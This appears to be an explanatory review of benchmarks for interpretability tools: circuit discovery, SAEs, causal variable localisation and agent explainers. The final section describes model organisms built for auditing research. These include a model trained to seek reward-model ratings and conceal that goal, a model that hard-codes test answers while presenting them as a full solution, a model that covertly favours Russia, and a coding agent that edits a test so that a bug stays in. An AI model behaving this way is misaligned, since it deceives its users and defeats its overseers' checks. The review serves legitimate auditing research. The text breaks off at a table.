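The last column compares randomly drawn scores from the two methods, so 50% would mean no difference. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but InterpBench separated them clearly. The order varies by task. On a network that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC. These results don't establish whether the ranking holds in ordinary trained models.

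The networks have very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suspect come from training to 100% on both measures. This may explain part of ACDC's lead, because subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching depend on gradients and ACDC does not. The evidence is mixed, because edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also depends on gradients and does about as well as ACDC, and other researchers had already raised problems with the plain version. A designer could test this by saving each network at several stages of training and checking whether the ranking changes as the gradients shrink.

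The other reason concerns the answer key, which zero ablation had already cast some doubt on. The discrepancy is large in some cases, such as a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens. Setting a component outside that network's circuit to zero changed the output a median of 75% of the time, and every time in the worst case.

The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to have a large effect when its output is set to zero. Suppose the circuit's component outputs 3x, another component always outputs 2, and the model adds them. Patching the second component from a different input, or replacing its output with the average, changes nothing because the output is always the same. But setting it to zero turns 3x + 2 into 3x. Whether the constant belongs to the mechanism depends on the definition of a circuit, so designers need to state their definition. Most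 of the outside components with large effects have nearly constant outputs, but Gupta and colleagues found a few that they could not explain this way.

Ablating all the components outside the circuit together disrupts the network's outputs more. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these components with their averages, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the network that counts "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a loose standard for a fraction between 0 and 1. They attribute this to the number of simultaneous replacements, which can push the activations far from any that occurred in training. But faithfulness measurements normally use this kind of ablation, so even the correct circuit could score poorly, and a method that searches for the most faithful circuit might choose a wrong one. Evaluators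 can check how often this happens on a benchmark with a known circuit.

### Generating activations without a network

SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for testing SAEs, does without a network. They define 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and compute every activation as

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive) and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are active at a time.

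With 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. A feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others.

The generator draws a random number for each feature and activates the feature if its number exceeds a threshold. Some of the numbers tend to rise and fall together, which makes the corresponding features correlated. The thresholds differ across features because a few concepts in natural data are common and most are rare. The base rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

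Another rule arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 hierarchical trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is active, much as a golden retriever must be a dog and a dog must be an animal. Features with the same parent cannot be active together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

The generator records all of this, so evaluators can measure several things they could only estimate in a real model. They pair the SAE's directions with the true ones and compute the average similarity. They count how many different true features the SAE has found. They also use the F1 score to check whether each SAE feature is active at the right times. This score combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of true occurrences that the SAE detects.

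The best F1 score for any type of SAE was about 0.88, while simple supervised probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, whereas an SAE has to discover the features for itself. Still, the probes' success shows that the information was available in linear form. Researchers often attribute poor SAE performance on language models to failures of the linear representation hypothesis. That explanation doesn't apply here, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the SAEs and how researchers train them.

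Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each feature's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other type but were poor at recovering the true features. When the researchers increased the overlap between features, reconstruction got worse for the other SAEs but improved for the Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their recovery of the true features declined. They were apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. This failure would be hard to see in a real language model, where a researcher could measure the improved reconstruction but not the recovery of the true features.

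Knowing the features also makes it possible to construct a perfect SAE, which Chanin used to test the standard scores. On one of them, spurious correlation removal, it ranked below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. Another, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few SAE features. It was much more reliable, but SAEs came close to the maximum score too easily. On single-feature tasks, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

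Such findings can depend on the generator's settings. When Chanin tried reasonable variations of the artificial data, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the SAEs' true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which settings match a language model, since that would require knowing how many features it has and how they are related. The benchmark's high overlap between features is especially doubtful for large models, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even 10 trillion features in a model with 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the benchmark's do.

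The linear representation hypothesis may also not hold for some concepts, and simple trees and correlations may not capture how real concepts relate. Because no network uses the activations, an SAE can score well without evidence that its features affect behaviour.

### Asking agents to explain a known circuit

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can explain what each component of a circuit does once the components have been found. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of InterpBench's networks and leaves out the Mary-and-John task, which an agent might know from the literature. The circuits contain 163 components in total, and the original programs show what each one is for.

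The agent receives the circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, then writes and runs code to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, it can make another, up to three in all. At the end it assigns each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that marks certain tokens, and describes the component's role in words. It also states what task the whole network performs.

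Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, where three people graded the descriptions of ten components:

| Model behind the agent | Correct labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code runs without error | Llama-3-8B: correct / partly correct / wrong |
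|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The label scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are harder to get right, and even the best agents scored well below full marks on them.

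The proposals of the three stronger models nearly always followed from what the agent had observed, but testing them was harder. One agent, studying a network that flags spam keywords, proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to patch the MLP and ablate one of its neurons, but neither test would show whether earlier tokens were involved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran reliably but designed weaker tests.

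An agent can also identify the task without studying the mechanism. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, with both using the same underlying model. Both identified 76.7% of the tasks. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Task accuracy therefore partly measures what an agent can infer from inputs and outputs alone, so a benchmark of explanations needs to check how the agent reached its answer.

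The circuit in the Llama-3-8B test adds three numbers. Earlier researchers had located it, and Khan and colleagues established the role of each component through targeted interventions. They deliberately included some components that seem important because the answer can be read from their activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. Intervening on these components has little effect on the output.

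Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the benchmark, got seven of the ten components wrong. It often treated a correlation between a component's signal and the answer as evidence that the component helped cause the answer. The benchmark may give agents little reason to avoid this mistake, because every component they receive belongs to the circuit. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, and the graders differed, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on using the benchmark to choose an agent for work on real models.

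### What more realism costs

Designers can make a model with a known mechanism more like an ordinary model by training its weights, giving it many tasks or making its features overlap, but each of these changes makes the mechanism less certain.

A compiled network follows its program by construction, but a trained network is known to follow its program only under the interventions and on the inputs that its designers tried. Beyond those, its answer key is a hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues note that the strictness loss keeps components outside the circuit constant on inputs from the task, but not necessarily on others. Designers can reduce the risk of a wrong key by checking the finished network with a kind of ablation that they did not use in training, as Gupta and colleagues did, and by publishing any results that disagree with the key.

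Each network described so far performs only one task, but Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that implement many circuits. Such models would be more like language models, which perform many subtasks to predict the next word. A component outside the counting circuit might then belong to the sorting circuit, so it could no longer be idle on every input. The designers would need a separate key for each task. They would also have to decide what should happen when an experimenter patches an activation from a sorting problem into a counting problem, because the original programs do not define this case.

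Features can overlap in SynthSAEBench without making the ground truth uncertain, because its generator records which features are active. In a network, however, overlap makes interventions less precise. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15, a feature with a strength of 5 along one also contributes 0.75 along the other, so patching one feature disturbs the other. The designers would then have to choose how much effect to tolerate from features outside the circuit, instead of requiring none, and a tool's score would depend partly on that choice.

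Designers can limit these drawbacks by building the same task at several levels of realism. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both the compiled and the strictly trained versions of their tasks. On almost every task, ACDC identified the right components at least as well in the compiled version as in the trained one. If a tool does much worse on the trained version, the tool's designers can look for the cause in a network whose circuit they still largely know before trying the tool on a model whose circuit nobody knows.

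## Testing methods on simple tasks in ordinary trained models

Benchmarks on ordinary trained models check predictions about interventions, because there is no list of true components to check a tool against. The designers choose a task that the model performs well and pair each input with a fixed counterfactual input. A tool scores well if interventions based on its output change or preserve the model's answer as the designers predicted.

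RAVEL, from 2024, applied this idea to facts about entities such as cities. An experimenter might prompt a model for the continent, country or language of Paris. Suppose a tool reports the directions in which the model stores a city's continent, and the experimenter replaces the values along those directions with values from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. A tool that overwrites everything the model stores about Paris passes the continent test but fails the language test.

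Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in MIB and added four tasks of their own choosing. The Mary-and-John task and two-digit arithmetic were already well studied. The other two were not, and Mueller and colleagues chose them for that reason, because methods developed on the same few tasks may improve only on those. One is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The other is ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions that developers have long used to compare language models. The table gives the share of correct answers for each model:

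| Task | GPT-2 small (117M) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | Gemma-2 (2B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 92% | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| Colour questions | 6% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Addition | 0% | 37% | 65% | 96% |
| Subtraction | 10% | 29% | 43% | 88% |
| ARC, easy | 3% | 73% | 79% | 93% |
| ARC, challenge | 3% | 58% | 59% | 79% |

Mueller and colleagues test GPT-2 small, the model researchers have studied most, only on the Mary-and-John task because it can't do the others. To discourage overfitting, they keep a private test set, which for this task uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

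### Scoring circuits at every size

One of MIB's two tracks asks for a circuit. Its basic measure is the faithfulness ratio f, which is 0 for the fully ablated network and 1 for the whole one. But f depends on the circuit's size, and most methods produce a ranking of connections that the user can cut off anywhere. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and compute two areas:

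CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit containing a proportion k of the connections, where k runs from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when small circuits perform the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size behave like the whole network.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is 0 for an empty circuit, 0.6 with 10% of the connections, 1.2 with either 20% or 50%, and 1 with all of them. If we join the points with straight lines, CPR is 1.03, and the same rule applied to the gaps |1 − f| gives a CMD of 0.21. The middle circuits outperform the network, perhaps because they leave out heads that oppose the right answer. In CPR, their high scores offset the low scores of the smallest circuits, whereas CMD counts both as departures from the network. CPR is therefore better for finding which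 components help with a task, and CMD for finding the whole algorithm, including the parts that lower performance.

The next table compares ten methods on the Mary-and-John task. The "Known circuit" column gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better. Its scores come from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to follow a prescribed circuit, as in InterpBench. The last two columns give CMD, where lower is better.

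| Method | How it ranks connections | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | Patches every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP), counterfactual | Estimates the effect of each patch from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean | The same, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal | The same, with learned replacements | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
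| EAP-IG-inputs | Averages gradients at several points between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | The same, but between the two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution patching | Estimates effects for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | The same, with averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | Compares what one component writes with what the next reads | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
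| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which connections it can mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | – | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average across all tasks, models and both area scores. EAP-IG-activations and uniform gradient sampling come close on CMD, but EAP-IG-activations takes longer to run and uniform gradient sampling needs more memory. Methods that select whole components do badly, partly because the scoring counts all of a selected component's outgoing connections as part of the circuit.

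CMD gets worse as the tasks come closer to ordinary use. For EAP-IG-inputs on Llama-3.1, it is 0.01 on the Mary and John task and about 0 on arithmetic, but 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easy ARC questions and 0.22 on the challenging ones. The plain gradient estimate does better on the challenging questions, at 0.18, though it is supposed to be the cruder approximation. Exact edge patching was not run on the larger models because it takes too long, and it would need much more compute on a frontier model.

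### Comparing the known circuit with ordinary models

MIB ran the same ten methods on the same task in a model with a built-in circuit and in ordinary models, so its circuit scores allow a rough check of whether success on the built-in circuit carries over.

Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. We ranked the ten methods in the table by their score on the known circuit and again by how close their circuits come to the full model. The correlation between these rankings is −0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG-activations, the top method on the known circuit, also does well on GPT-2, but across all ten methods the known-circuit score is almost no help in predicting how close a method's circuits come to the full GPT-2 model.

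Exact edge patching accounts for much of the difference. It is the worst method on the known circuit, scoring below a random ranking, but the best on GPT-2 and ninth of ten on Qwen-2.5. Without it, the correlations are 0.35 and 0.58. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. ACDC, which did well on InterpBench's own networks, also patches one connection at a time, but it tests each one after removing those it has already rejected.

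These correlations are weak evidence about transfer in general. The known-circuit score counts correct connections and CMD measures behaviour, so a method could score well on one and badly on the other even if both measures were accurate. Only one model has a known circuit, and it is small. Several methods are variants of one another, and four tie at 0.03 on GPT-2. With only ten methods, a correlation of 0.65 is borderline statistically significant.

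The rankings on the two ordinary models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, have a correlation of 0.47, so the ranking on the artificial model predicted the Qwen-2.5 ranking at least as well as the GPT-2 ranking did. The ranking on any one model may not predict the ranking on another well. If so, replacing an artificial model with GPT-2 would not make a benchmark a much better guide to frontier models.

### Looking for one variable

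MIB's other track asks where a model represents a particular intermediate value. For addition, Mueller and colleagues write down a small program that a model might follow, in which one variable records whether the units produce a carry. The test works as follows:

1. Take 17 + 25 as the base input. The units sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input. The units sum to 7, so the carry is 0.
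3. Run the program on 17 + 25, but give the carry the value it has in 30 + 47. The program now outputs 32.
4. Run the language model on 17 + 25, and patch the features that the tool identified as the carry with their values from 30 + 47.
5. If the model also answers 32, count this pair as a success.

The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of pairs on which the model and the program agree. Half of the counterfactual inputs are random sums. The other half resemble the base input more closely. For example, the base input 17 + 75 is paired with 11 + 71, which has the same tens digits but no carry.

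For multiple-choice questions, the program first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. A tool has to find the features that represent the position and keep them apart from those that represent the letter. The table shows accuracy on Llama-3.1, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, easy ARC | Carry, addition | Country, RAVEL |
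|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77% (91%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) | 58% (64%) |
| Selected raw dimensions | 66% (73%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) | 53% (59%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 72% (83%) | 37% (56%) | 48% (54%) |
| Selected SAE features | 58% (65%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) | 50% (57%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (72%) | 35% (45%) | 47% (53%) |

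DAS usually comes first, as expected for a method that learns new directions in the model's activation space and trains them to maximise the benchmark's own score. The comparison between SAE features and raw dimensions (individual numbers in the activation, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons) is more informative, because the same procedure selected among both. SAE features did no better than raw dimensions, and did worse in every comparison in this table. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available SAEs and did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method.

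The low scores for the carry in addition are harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1, the best method scored 65% in its best layer, compared with 91% for the position of the answer in the colour questions. On Gemma-2, which splits numbers into separate digits, scores were at chance. The tools may have missed a carry variable that the model represents non-linearly. Or the model may add without one, in which case the low scores are correct and a score of 95% would be misleading. Nobody knows which, because the program used as the answer key is only a hypothesis about the model.

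### Gains in an open competition

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track.

The successful circuit methods mostly refined existing ones. On the Mary-and-John task, one team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR from 2.30 to 2.43 on GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. Another removed connections that seemed to help in one sample of the data and hurt in another. Its CMD scores were among the best on most tasks, but on Llama-3.1's colour questions it scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG-inputs. A third team measured the effect of entire paths from input to output. Tested only on GPT-2, where its CMD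 was 0.02, this method would have seemed among the best available, but its CMD on Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, the same reversal as with exact edge patching.

A CPR above 2 means that the circuits favor the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, averaged over all sizes. EAP-IG-inputs reaches 3.20 on Gemma-2 for the Mary and John task, while its CMD there is only 0.04. Circuits with an average f of 3.20 must differ from the model by at least 2.20 on average, so the two scores must come from different selections of connections. The circuit a method finds with high performance may therefore not be the one that matches the model.

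In the variable track, both entries extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carry, it scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. The team submitted no carry result for the more flexible entry.

Arad and colleagues call for further controls and warn that very flexible non-linear methods can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, by learning to compute it themselves. A higher score on this track is therefore good evidence about the model only if the tool is too simple to do the task on its own. Many combinations of model and task have no submissions, so it is unclear how widely the gains hold.

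### What the design decides in advance

The results of a benchmark of this kind depend partly on the choice of counterfactual input. In the multiple-choice task, suppose the right answer is D in the base input and B in the counterfactual, and both label their options A to D. Patching in the position of the counterfactual's answer makes the model choose the second option, which is B. Patching in its letter also gives B, so a tool that confuses the two variables would pass. The designers can distinguish the variables only by also changing the letters, so that the second option in the base input has a different label from the right answer in the counterfactual.

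The scoring can also favour some methods. MIB evaluates a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual input. On GPT-2, EAP has a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when it uses the same kind of replacement to find the circuit, but about 0.3 when it uses average or learned activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the counterfactual version searches under conditions closer to those of the test. On the model with the known circuit, the counterfactual version does worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for average activations and 0.77 for learned ones. This is only one model, but some of the counterfactual version's advantage on GPT-2 may come from its similarity to the test rather than from finding the mechanism more accurately.

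The variable track also drops every example on which the model gets either the base input or a counterfactual wrong. Gemma-2 answers only 65% of the additions correctly, so this removes at least a third of the addition pairs, and well over half if errors on the two inputs are independent. The results therefore describe only cases the model gets right, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain how it succeeds. An auditor usually wants to know about failures, such as a session in which a coding agent edits a test and leaves the bug in place. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

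### Circuits under changed prompts

MIB uses fixed templates for each task, but users often want to draw conclusions about the task in general. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found with one kind of prompt still works with another. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: the Mary and John task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box.

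They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts. They then tested the circuit on another variant, and counted the transfer as a failure only if the circuit was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

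Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. They transferred both ways for all nine sequence-completion pairs but for only 3 of the 21 Mary-and-John pairs. Some losses in faithfulness were large. On Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

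When transfer fails in only one direction, the model doesn't need separate mechanisms, because one variant may use everything the other does plus something extra. For example, a circuit for three people might work for two even if the circuit for two fails for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for what people would call the same task.

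A high faithfulness score can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks. On Llama-3.1, a circuit found from addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than the fully ablated network. A circuit found from the box task alone scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found from an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections came from the two separate circuits, with 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who didn't know the tasks were mixed would have reported one faithful circuit and had no reason to look for a second.

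As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections seem important for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar importance scores don't guarantee a common mechanism. An easier step for benchmark designers is to include several phrasings of each task and report faithfulness on phrasings the method did not see.

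### Circuits that any task would need

A circuit might also work well because it contains components that the model needs for everything. Most faithfulness tests cannot detect this because they cover only one task at a time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic puzzles, the Mary and John task, and both parts of ARC.

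For each example, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other five. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should reduce accuracy on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

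With heads and MLPs as the components and EAP-IG as the method, the difference was 0.7 percentage points, so removing the circuit for science questions would typically damage addition about as much as removing addition's own circuit. Ranking individual neurons inside the MLPs instead raised the difference to 29.4 points. But the important neurons varied greatly between examples. On the typical task, the shared circuit covered 88.6% of an example's important components at the level of heads and MLPs, and only 3.9% at the level of neurons. In a smaller test on Gemma-2, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

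So the coarse circuits are stable but not specific, and the fine ones have the opposite problem. Li and Subramani found that all six tasks in one Llama model shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs and three of them attention heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. The shared components seem to serve general functions. Addition does depend on them, but a reader would learn little about how the model adds from a tool that lists them as the addition circuit.

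Li and Subramani consider a more favourable reading, that reuse is a sign the model has learned general operations. A model might use the same heads to retrieve the right name in one prompt and the right colour in another, which could help it generalise. Earlier researchers took a 78% overlap between the heads for two tasks in GPT-2 medium as evidence of a shared algorithm. Distinguishing a shared algorithm from general-purpose components requires checking unrelated tasks too, and Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and ARC. A benchmark could include this check with little extra work by scoring each submitted circuit on a task for which it should be useless.

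### Circuits that depend on the method

Li and Subramani also extracted every circuit with a second method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal for passing importance back through the network. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so a circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

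Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a similar disagreement on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They ran six methods from a toolkit that their company, Lexsi Labs, develops, and checked each method's top 15 components against 15 attention heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Three gradient-based methods recovered 60% to 67% of those heads. Contextual decomposition recovered none, yet its circuit scored 0.89 for faithfulness when they patched everything else from a counterfactual input, and 1.00 when they set everything else to zero.

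This doesn't mean either circuit is wrong. Twelve of the 15 components that contextual decomposition chose were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not study, and patching the first MLP in GPT-2 almost always changes the answer. The comparison also comes from a single run. But it shows that two circuits can both pass a faithfulness test while leading a researcher to different parts of the model. The type of ablation also matters. The gradient-based method with the highest overlap with the known heads scored 1.00 with patching, which tied for first place, but only 0.22 with zero ablation, which put it fifth of six.

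A tie-breaking rule can produce what looks like strong evidence that two models share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared a normal model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they selected the ten most important attention heads in each, the overlap was 0.67. Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by picking the head that came first in its list, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

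Sheng and Fu's models learned only an artificial proof task, so the size of this effect may not carry over to ordinary language models. The mistake could still occur anywhere, and a random baseline catches it. They also extracted circuits repeatedly from one model and found that the groups of connections overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped by about 0.76. They recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the threshold, how they broke ties and the score for a random selection.

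### Several correct answers

Better reporting would not help if the evidence fits more than one explanation equally well. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense and finds that they can fail to be so in four ways:

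- Different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour with zero error.
- One circuit can have several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms can match the network's computation perfectly, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
- One algorithm can match several different parts of the network's activation space equally well.

Two different algorithms can always give the same outputs. Suppose a network must detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check for "first on, second off" and for "second on, first off", and accept either. Patching an intermediate value can distinguish the two algorithms if the network contains the values for only one of them, but a network with many spare dimensions may contain the values for both.

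If this is common in large models, a perfect score on MIB's variable track would show that an algorithm is compatible with the model, but a rival algorithm might also score perfectly. Designers can reduce the problem by comparing tools with plausible rivals on the same interventions. They can also require an explanation to meet several criteria at once, a proposal that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses.

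Others doubt that uniqueness is the right goal. In causal abstraction, the theory behind MIB's variable track, one network can have several valid higher-level descriptions, much as "the thermostat turned the heating on" and a description of its wiring can both be true. Sheng and Fu also cite earlier work in which the algorithm and the types of component stayed the same across training and model sizes, while the specific heads that carried out the algorithm changed. On this view, a tool that identifies different heads in two models may still be right about both, and a benchmark should score the description at the level where it is stable. This works when two explanations are compatible, but it is less help to an auditor who has one explanation in which a model is trying to deceive and another in which it isn't.

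### Untrained networks as a control

A final check is to apply the tool where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions, because the analyses did not guard properly against chance findings. The paper reports that the problem with SAEs and saliency maps on untrained networks also affects probes and even causal analyses.

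A positive result on an untrained network can be correct. Random layers still pass on information about their input, so a probe may really be able to read the first name in a sentence from them. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent the name. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

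Li and Subramani's data include something close to this control. They tracked OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, through pretraining and measured how consistently the same components appeared in the circuits for different examples. Consistency was highest near the start and declined afterwards, although the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. Because a model can have a consistent circuit before it can do the task, such a circuit is poor evidence of a mechanism for the task.

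MIB's random baseline ranks the connections of a trained model at random. Beating it shows that a method does better than guessing, but not that the method avoids finding structure in noise. MIB's scoring would not work on an untrained network. Such a network has no real preference for the right answer, so the denominator of the faithfulness ratio would be close to zero. The variable track would also drop nearly all its examples because the network would get them wrong.

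*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader test, which treats an explanation as a statistical estimate to be reported with its uncertainty and compared with explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes. To apply this to the carry variable, a designer could train the same tool on a false hypothesis, for example that the tens digit goes up by one when the first number is odd. If a flexible tool can make the model behave as though it followed that rule, its success with the carry reflects the tool's flexibility more than how the model adds.

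## Planting a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning

MIB specifies in advance which variable a tool should look for, such as the carry in addition. Someone auditing a deployed model doesn't know what to look for. The model might flatter its users, favour one country in policy discussions or fake test results, or it might do nothing wrong. Researchers use model organisms to test tools on this problem, because the auditor has to find the planted quirk without being told what it is.

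Anthropic introduced a test of this kind in 2025 and called it an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, and SAEs were among the tools they used. But four teams and one model are too few to tell how much each tool contributed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that a game with human auditors is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

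### An agent as the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore use a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. Their benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour resembles that of the coding agent that edited a test. When given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that only returns the answers needed to pass the tests, and presents it as a complete solution. Some of the other models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

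Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the designers planted it in two ways and hid it in two ways. To plant it, they trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. When asked about the behaviour, the models often gave replies that revealed it, so the designers had another model remove the revealing parts. They then trained half of each group only to imitate the cleaned replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They trained the rest to avoid the original replies as well, using a method called KTO, and these models reveal the behaviour less often.

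The auditor can always chat with the model, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. It finishes with ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The table shows the share of successful runs for several tools, with 16 runs for each model and tool:

| What the auditor has | Successful runs |
|---|---|
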